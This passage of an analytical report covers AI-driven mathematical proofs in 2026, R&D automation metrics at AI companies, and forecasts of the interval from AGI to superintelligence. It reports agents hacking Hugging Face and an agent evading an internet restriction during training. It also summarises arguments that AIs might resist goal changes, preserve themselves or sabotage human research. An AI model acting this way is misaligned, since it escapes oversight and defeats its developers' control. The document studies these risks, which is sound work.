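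The manuscripts with Lean proofs are much more reliable than the others, provided that their formal statements are right. The count of 722 papers is a poor measure of importance, since nobody can assess so many within weeks. The overlap with Bloom's list is more informative, because he chose those problems before OpenAI solved them. The zeta result may soon be of mostly historical interest, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would settle the location of all the nontrivial zeros.

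### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0

- u is the velocity at each point and time, and the left side is the fluid's acceleration.
- p is the pressure.
- ν (nu) is the viscosity, which smooths out motion.
- f is any force from outside.

Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blow-up. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. A solver can prove either that blow-ups never happen without an outside force or that one happens under some smooth force.

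A blow-up is hard to construct even with the force f, because the growing terms in the equation must cancel so exactly that f stays smooth. Anyone can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and rearrange the equation to calculate the force it needs, but that force normally becomes infinite too. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and becomes ever longer and thinner while its energy stays finite.

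On 1 September 2026, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify it in Lean. If all 10,000 had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 years of full-time work for one person. The estimates predict this kind of gain from copying agents when a problem has an automatic check, but Genewein's ASI would have to outdo about 450 times as much expert work.

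The idea of using the force came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, then extended it with the help of LLMs and in August proved a blow-up for the Euler equations with a smooth force. In Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned to forcing after information about his and Alpöge's work had reached it. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies the allegations. The company states that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

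Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result, if it holds up, by far the most important proof an AI model had yet found. The result solves the problem as the Clay Institute wrote it. But many experts think of the problem as having no outside force, and Scientific American reports that nobody knows whether the method extends to that version. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, which requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance by mathematicians, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

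On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up without any force. The proof depends on a numerical certificate that was still unreleased, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* adds that nobody outside the team had checked the claim.

### The Riemann hypothesis

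On the same day, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by himself and Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. For primes below a trillion, the estimate is off by about 38,000 out of 37.6 billion. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes below x is at most a constant times √x × log x.

Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude supplied key steps, including the length of a chain of transformations called theta lifts, which IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes. "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," Alpöge wrote, and he admitted that he had not mastered all the mathematics involved. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the work with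 AI had produced over 250,000 pages.

Outsiders checked this proof quickly because it came as Lean code. A day later, Lean's developers and users certified in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code compiles, that several independent checkers accept the proof, and that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Lean's mathematical library. Experts had carefully vetted that statement. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

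HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that another checker, Sutherland, also tested whether statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis follow from the proof. This helps check that the formal statement has the intended meaning, because a subtly wrong one probably wouldn't imply them. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was 98 or 99 per cent confident in the proof.

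The Alpöge/Claude proof is very probably correct, but nobody can yet fully explain why it works. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working draft of an explanation, written with three AI systems. The draft still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.

### The disputed enzyme system

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

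If the group is right, Claude may have worked partly from what its users had told it. Finding out where the idea came from would require comparing dated records of the group's work and of its conversations with Claude, because laboratory experiments can only establish what an enzyme does. Until independent researchers have made that comparison, the enzyme system is poor evidence that AI can make discoveries in biology on its own.

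### Unreported failures and overlooked literature

Terence Tao complained in a 2026 lecture, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, that "successes are announced and failures are not." Without the number of attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate. The published rates are low. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, or 2.5 per cent, close to Astra's 3 per cent on Bloom's harder list. Success is more common on problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In the second round of the First Proof project, mathematicians supplied ten such problems from their own work. Four AI systems tried them, and human referees gave at least one passing grade on seven.

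Unreported failures distort estimates of how reliably AI makes discoveries, but a verified proof, such as the Riemann proof, remains correct no matter how many other attempts at famous problems failed. The failures matter more for judging whether a system is an ASI, because an ASI would have to succeed across virtually all domains.

The objection that the answer was already in the literature was correct for GPT-5 in 2025. It is weak for famous problems, since specialists are unlikely to have overlooked a published proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but harder to dismiss for obscure ones. There is also a wide middle ground between copying a solution and inventing one, in which a system adapts techniques from several papers. Adamczewski and Bloom regard that as potentially legitimate research, and they warn that even famous problems may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone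 had missed. The Navier–Stokes and enzyme disputes raise a newer concern, that a model may receive unpublished ideas from its users, which a literature search would not find.

### The grades of novelty so far

| Case | What people contributed | Highest grade the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cap sets, 4×4 matrices | The problem and the scoring program | New result |
| GPT-5's ten Erdős problems (2025) | The solutions, in earlier papers | None |
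| Astra's five Erdős problems (2026) | The problems and their formal statements | New result |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Not established | New result, for those with sound Lean proofs |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | The idea of forcing, and steering | New result |
| Riemann hypothesis | The approach, and steering | New result; a new concept is possible |
| Enzyme system | Four years of study, by the Copenhagen group's account | Disputed |

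Most of these results also involved new combinations. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier case in which AI solved a problem using a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to it. Related techniques solved other important problems within days. AI systems can therefore make new combinations that mathematicians find useful.

No case yet establishes that an AI system formed a new concept. People had posed every problem, and in the Navier–Stokes case they also had the central idea. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often harder than answering it, and their benchmark doesn't test that ability. But mathematicians have had little time to study the new proofs and may need years to decide whether one contains a new concept or a clever arrangement of old ones.

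The Riemann proof weakens the case for an abstraction barrier whether or not Claude's part of it contains a new concept. If it does, the barrier doesn't exist, at least in mathematics. If it only rearranges known ideas, then systems can help settle problems that mathematicians couldn't solve for 167 years without forming new concepts, so the barrier would block far less than its proponents suppose. The argument is weaker to the extent that Alpöge's steering supplied what Claude lacked, and it doesn't apply to sciences where answers have to be confirmed by experiment or observation.

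## Where AI effort goes: motives, spending and company records

AI systems that can do research can do it on any subject, and their owners don't always choose AI. In September 2026 OpenAI had thousands of agents working on the Navier–Stokes equations, and a proof about fluids does little for the next model. The growth models assume that every copy of an expert-level AGI works on improving AI. That could come about in three ways:

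- Owners assign their systems to AI research.
- The systems choose to improve themselves because it helps them reach their goals.
- People use AI for ordinary work, and records of that work help developers train the next model.

### Whether AI systems would choose to improve themselves

The best-known argument that they would comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and from Nick Bostrom. Some steps help with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have a reason to take them. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t* lists the usual examples, including staying in operation, acquiring resources, improving one's capabilities and resisting changes to one's goals. A system that makes paperclips and one that forecasts the weather would both do better if they were more capable. If Anyone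 Builds It's *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concludes that AIs able to improve themselves probably will.

The law professor Peter Salib starts from the same premises and reaches the opposite conclusion. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that if a more capable AI with different goals endangers humans, it also endangers the AI that built it. In effect, two items on the list conflict, because a system that makes itself more capable risks losing its goals. He uses words like "fear" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act, and his argument doesn't require the system to feel anything.

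Salib considers several ways in which a system might avoid the danger and finds a problem with each:

- **Giving the successor the same goal.** If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible *itself*, the successor becomes a rival for the same steel.
- **Training the successor on the same reward.** The successor may still learn a different goal. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests in rooms that had more chests than keys. In rooms with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest, so it had learned to value keys.
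- **Making exact copies.** Copies have the same goals, but goals that refer to the system itself would again make them rivals.
- **Moving to faster hardware.** Salib considers this fairly safe, but building chips takes many steps that humans could notice and stop.

A system's behavior then depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, see the danger, and pass on its goals reliably (a form of alignment).

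| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the system does |
|---|---|
| It sees the danger before it can do either of the other things | Waits until it can pass on its goals |
| It can improve itself, then sees the danger, and only later can pass on its goals | Improves for a while, then stops |
| It can pass on its goals before it sees the danger | Improves without a pause |

Salib expects AIs to gain the easiest ability first. Most people can understand the danger, very few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly the human level for a time, "at least if AIs have their way." They might sabotage human research to prevent a stronger rival.

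A small calculation shows how much the argument depends on the stakes. Suppose that a successor with the same goals would achieve k times as much as the present system, that one with other goals would achieve nothing the present system values, and that p is the chance that the goals survive. The system gains from improving itself if

p × k > 1.

If the successor would achieve ten times as much, a chance of just over 10 per cent is enough. If it would achieve only a tenth more, the chance has to exceed 91 per cent. Salib also points out that companies stop running old models once they have better ones. A system that expects this has little to lose, so it might accept a risk that a system that expected to keep running would refuse.

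The system could also improve with little risk to its goals by making its own code run faster or writing better software around itself, neither of which requires new training. Salib's obstacle applies most strongly to improvements that require training a new model, which have brought most of the progress so far.

Salib's argument is weakest where owners make the decision. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving* notes that once AIs can improve AI, their makers will have them do it, and that this has in some ways already started. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 because researchers told it to. Such cases don't refute Salib, because he excludes systems with no model of their own goals. But they mean the interval between AGI and ASI could be short even if he is right about what AI systems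 would choose for themselves.

### Improvement through ordinary use

Ordinary use of AI can also contribute to better AI, even when no person or machine decides to do research, because it leaves records of what people asked for and whether the result worked.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment that used such records. The company found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude at which a researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. Anthropic used the moments only as a test, but a developer could train on thousands of them, using the outcome of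 each session as the answer key.

Anthropic had picked moments when the researchers went wrong, so the 64 per cent doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was strong, the models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. If these rates held generally, fewer than about a third of the researchers' moves would have to be strong for Claude to win at least half of all comparisons.

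Learning from ordinary use is probably too slow to get a system from AGI to ASI. Most users ask for things that people can already do, and training on records of their use makes a model more reliable at those tasks. The records help most when the users are researchers, as at Anthropic.

### How companies divide their computers

How a company uses its computers shows its priorities. Anthropic disclosed its finances on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses the figures to estimate how the company divided its computing bill.

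| Use of computing power | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (52%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Revenue gives AI companies a strong reason to use their computing power for customers instead of research. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, almost $7 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, and it reported that demand exceeded its computing power. Moving a dollar of computing from research to customers could therefore have brought in up to $7 immediately, though the extra customers might have paid less than the existing ones. Anthropic still devoted about two thirds of its computing spending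 to research, training and internal use.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the core of the business plan in the prospectus is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. Research also brings in revenue in a more ordinary way. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers about 40 per cent less per task than Opus 5, partly because it is more efficient.

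Anthropic's total research budget doesn't show how much AI effort goes into AI research, because it also covers training the models the company sells, running human researchers' experiments and employees' everyday use of Claude. The company doesn't publish the full split, but it has published the share that went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, safety work used about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research that week, and about 12 per cent of the computing power for research done by AI.

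Anthropic's need for revenue is growing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026. But its five largest computing contracts would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver, more than twice its revenue at the second quarter's pace. *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German investor site, reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and that the sale raised $81.3 billion. Revenue grew about 2.5-fold from the first quarter to the second, then about 1.5-fold in the third, to $17.0 billion. If growth keeps slowing, shareholders may prefer serving customers to research with a distant payoff, although the money from the sale lets Anthropic buy computers for both.

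OpenAI has postponed its own listing, so no comparable accounts exist. However, its *Research acceleration* post sets a target of having an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What the companies measure

AI companies' own records are the most direct evidence of how much AI research AI now does. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a 2025 workshop, Newman, Khan and colleagues describe two ways to read these records. Some observers see AI's role in the research pipeline as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Which reading fits depends on what each figure measures.

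| Record | What it counts | Who or what judges | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | Share of AI research work that Claude "leads" | Claude | Under 1% (February 2026) to 26% (August 2026) |
| Anthropic's merged code | Share of new lines in the company's codebase that Claude wrote | Software that tracks who wrote each line | Low single digits (before February 2025) to over 80% (May 2026) |
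| Anthropic's open-ended coding sessions | Share that succeed without corrections | Claude | About 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026 |
| Anthropic's training-code test | How many times faster Claude makes a small training program | A timer | About 3 times (May 2025) to 52 times (April 2026) |
| OpenAI's research tasks | Share of tasks of two to four hours that agents complete | OpenAI | 46% in October 2026 |

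### Anthropic's automation index

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026 Claude worked at AL3 or higher on more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and at AL5 on none of it.

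To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including messages between employees, and grouped them into 378 basic categories. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. So Claude graded its own contribution, and its errors may be correlated, as errors between copies usually are.

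Part of the rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent within six months may come from the scale, so it doesn't necessarily mean a 26-fold improvement. If Claude was already doing large chunks of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved many of them from "collaborates" to "leads" at about the same time. The jump to AL5 may be harder, because a person has to stop checking the work altogether.

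### Code and training speed

Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of its code is conservative in one respect, because it counts only lines that reach the company's codebase and that its software can trace to Claude. Other programs generated some of the remaining lines. Company leaders have put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

Claude's share of the code is a weaker measure of how much human work it replaced. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the other 20 per cent was 1.6 times the 2024 amount. Most of Claude's code therefore seems to have added to what people were already writing. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Many employees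 thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

In the training-code test, Claude receives a program that trains a small model and has to make it run faster without failing the original checks. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast, so Claude's 52-fold speed-up is clearly superhuman at this task. But the result depends on how wasteful the starting program is, and Anthropic warns that it does not mean real training would speed up by as much. Companies have already optimised their own training software. When Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve Gemini's training software, training time fell by about 1 per cent.

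### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

The phrase "under human direction" matters a great deal in this definition. People still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed. An intern who gets stuck several times a day can still finish a three-day project if a colleague helps each time, so the announcement is compatible with agents having a much shorter time horizon when they work alone. The 46% in the table suggests a 50% horizon of two to four hours, perhaps a little less, far below METR's usual estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

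Ramez Naam, the critic of METR's chart, reads OpenAI's internal figures as showing a flat horizon while benchmark scores kept rising. If he is right, stronger models have done little to lengthen the real research tasks that agents can finish alone. But the figures could also be flat because researchers tend to give better agents harder tasks, which can keep the success rate level even as the agents improve. OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same set of tasks to tell which explanation is correct.

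### Why a high share need not mean faster progress

Amdahl's law limits how much faster research can run given these shares. If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would run only 1.35 times as fast. If Claude instead doubled the speed of the 90 per cent it takes part in and the rest stayed the same, research would run 1.8 times as fast. Both figures assume that the index reflects working time, which a count of tasks may not.

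Bottlenecks also move. Anthropic reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and that employees now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Claude also reviews every proposed code change. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website but missed the rest, so people still have to check.

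Automation can also raise AI's share of the work by adding work. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, so nobody would have done it. Such work is useful, but it raises AI's share without making any existing project finish sooner. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time. If all of them ran without a break, they worked as many hours as 130,000 full-time employees, but the company's results show no sign of progress on that scale.

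Estimates of speed are accordingly much lower than the shares suggest. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration of its progress. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark scores, with a confidence interval that includes twofold, so the two findings needn't conflict. Whether a twofold acceleration would keep growing depends on r, the returns to research, which the automation figures don't measure.

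Some of the evidence on speed is also thin. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's judgement of these risks in February 2026 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, although METR's own research shows that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research substantially long before automating it fully.

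Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that companies keep better records, including the capital share of their research spending, which is the fraction that goes to computers and other equipment rather than people. If a company has replaced researchers with AI, its capital share should rise, however productive its employees believe they are. They also want to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

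### Pauses and calls to slow down

Several owners also took effort away from AI research in 2026. After its agents hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express reports in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

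OpenAI's second pause went further. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. Agents need tools to do research, so this interrupted the self-improvement loop as well as the training of new models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, and by November ARC Prize was publishing scores for GPT-6.2.

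These pauses were short compared with the interval that the growth models estimate. If software efficiency triples every year, a company that stopped all progress for two weeks would end up about 4 per cent behind where it would otherwise be. A pause would have to last many months and cover most leading companies to change the interval much.

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic had written much the same in June, saying it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. But it added that training runs are far easier to hide than missile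 silos, and that a developer who secretly carried on could take the lead.

In September, Dario Amodei called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary describes the responses in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted labs to rely on independent evaluators. President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Anthropic went ahead with plans to admit outside evaluators, but Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that the company won't slow down on its own.

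## Expert surveys and forecasts of the time between AGI and ASI

In the growth models, the estimated interval is one to two and a half years from an expert-level start if hardware keeps growing at its recent pace, and much longer if experiments or a shortage of chips hold research back. Direct estimates from researchers and forecasters range from under a year to more than 30 years, partly because people mean different things by AGI and ASI.

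### What AI researchers expected

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which they contacted about 550 people in four groups and received 170 responses. To avoid the term AGI, they described a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They asked respondents how likely it was that, once such a machine exists, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years and within 30 years.

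| Group | Responses | Median chance within 2 years | Median chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 10% | 75% |

The overall medians roughly match a constant 5 per cent chance of ASI each year, which would make ASI more likely than not after about 14 years. For the most cited authors, the chance reaches 50 per cent only after 30 years. Two thirds of the responses came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised, and the AGI enthusiasts among them raised the overall figure considerably.

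The respondents also had other technology in mind. Only about 40 per cent listed neural networks among the approaches that might contribute most to human-level machines, fewer than chose cognitive science. Their answers predate LLMs, so they are weak evidence of how LLMs would develop.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. It uses the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is far more than Müller and Bostrom required. In the 2022 edition, which had 738 respondents, the median answer was a 60 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI. The median respondent therefore saw a 40 per cent chance that going from HLMI to ASI would take more than 30 years, even though HLMI would already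 do every task better than people.

Surveyed researchers now expect HLMI itself much sooner. The year by which they give it a 50% chance of arriving was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest edition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The latest edition appeared in September 2026, but its fieldwork dates from December 2024. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for it, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

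### Two similar questions with answers 56 years apart

AI Impacts also asks when to expect "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built that do the work better and more cheaply than people. In the latest edition, the forecast was an even chance of this by 2098, compared with 2042 for HLMI.

The order makes no sense if respondents took both definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the difference is so large, though the definitions and how the questions were asked may explain part of it. Respondents may think of a nurse or a judge when they read "occupation" and of something more like an exam question when they read "task".

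The two wordings give dates 56 years apart, almost three times the 19 years by which the HLMI date has moved since 2016. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalyses the 2023 answers, combining both wordings, and gets a median of 2073. It also finds that the HLMI date, the earlier of the two, has been reported far more widely than the date for occupations.

Subtracting a forecast date for AGI from one for ASI is unreliable when the dates come from different survey questions, because two questions with nearly the same meaning can produce dates half a century apart. Only a question that covers both stages, as Müller and Bostrom's did, gives usable evidence about the time between them.

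A small survey by the news site Cybernews asked the same people about both AGI and ASI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 103 researchers answered between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 22 per cent thought that AGI, at the level of a well-educated person, already existed, but only 6 per cent thought so of ASI. At least about 16 per cent therefore believe that AGI has arrived and ASI has not. Thirteen per cent expected ASI to take more than 25 years.

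### Forecasts on Metaculus

Metaculus users have been forecasting the time between AGI and ASI for years. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is about the first superintelligent AI. An older question is about the first superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions but doesn't act. The table gives the median forecasts in months.

| Date of the forecast | To a superintelligent AI | To a superintelligent oracle |
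|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (Metaculus) | 48 | 20.8 |
| February 2025 (Metaculus) | | 19.1 |
| July 2025 (Metaculus) | 29.9 | |
| October 2025 (Metaculus) | 32.6 | 21.2 |

Both questions start from a "weak" AGI, which has to pass a text-based Turing test and reach set scores on a language test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The forecasters expected an interval of two to three years, although this bar is much lower than matching the median adult on most tasks and so might imply a longer interval than in the surveys.

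The forecasters were also very unsure. In July 2025, their median forecast for a superintelligent AI was 30 months, but the middle half of the forecast ran from 8 months to 10 years, and 12 per cent of the probability lay beyond 50 years.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less, but it gives no date for ASI. Its more than 20 authors include deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Some extrapolations, which they call tentative, suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months.

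Their main calculation starts once AI does all AI research. It uses estimates of r, the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

That figure is one point in a wide range. In the standard growth model, with β = 1 and software efficiency initially tripling every year, progress reaches ten times its initial pace after about four years if r is 1.2, but after 11 months if r is 1.9. The estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill, who consider the data behind them weak.

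The authors say the evidence is mixed on whether limited computing power would slow the process, and they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow it. They also accept that AI could become superhuman in fields like mathematics long before it is superhuman in general. Because ASI has to be superior in virtually all domains, it might still take a long time to arrive even if AI research accelerates rapidly.

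### Forecasts from an automated coder to ASI

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario *AI 2027*, divides the way to ASI into milestones.

| Milestone | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI researcher | It would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI |
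| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | AI is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The group uses the third milestone as its definition of AGI, so its AGI is expert-level and already close to some definitions of ASI. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, ASI arrives about nine months after a superhuman programmer.

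*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of the automated coder from three inputs: how much AI speeds up programmers, the revenue of the leading AI company, and METR's time horizon. For the first input, Kokotajlo assumed in August that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these assumptions, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

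The time from there to ASI depends on things that are harder to measure, such as how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments. The group's model now also simulates the training run that each improvement needs, which makes very short intervals less likely. Eli Lifland shortens the model's result to allow for AI that improves chips and chip production. In each simulation, Brendan Halstead caps the time from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI at two, five or ten years, or sets no cap, with equal probability. AI Futures Project explains that the cap stands in for faster hardware research. It also keeps the interval to five years or less in about half of his simulations, regardless of the rest of the model.

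In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply revised their forecasts in response to METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they infer from the report that AI is already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of that happening so soon. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give top-expert-dominating AI a 35 to 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. If both arrived on that schedule, they would be less than a year apart. They also cite a simple model by Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives within about a year if software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

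### Forecasts of a longer wait

The AI Impacts dates for human-level machines, 2042 or 2098 depending on the wording, are far later than those of the AI Futures Project, which gives top-expert-dominating AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028. The difference may be due partly to wording and partly to timing, since the surveyed researchers answered in December 2024, almost two years before METR's report. None of these dates is an estimate of the time between AGI and ASI.

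The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts also expected slower change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert in the 2025 survey predicted that AI would be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, a smaller impact than would be expected if ASI already existed by then.

Naam uses company data to dispute both the fast forecasts and METR's chart. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. If he is right, the gap between the forecasts and real work is widening. His evidence covers only a few months, though, and his comparison depends on the tasks having stayed equally hard.

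Others accept the new evidence but draw a weaker conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

### Who makes the forecasts

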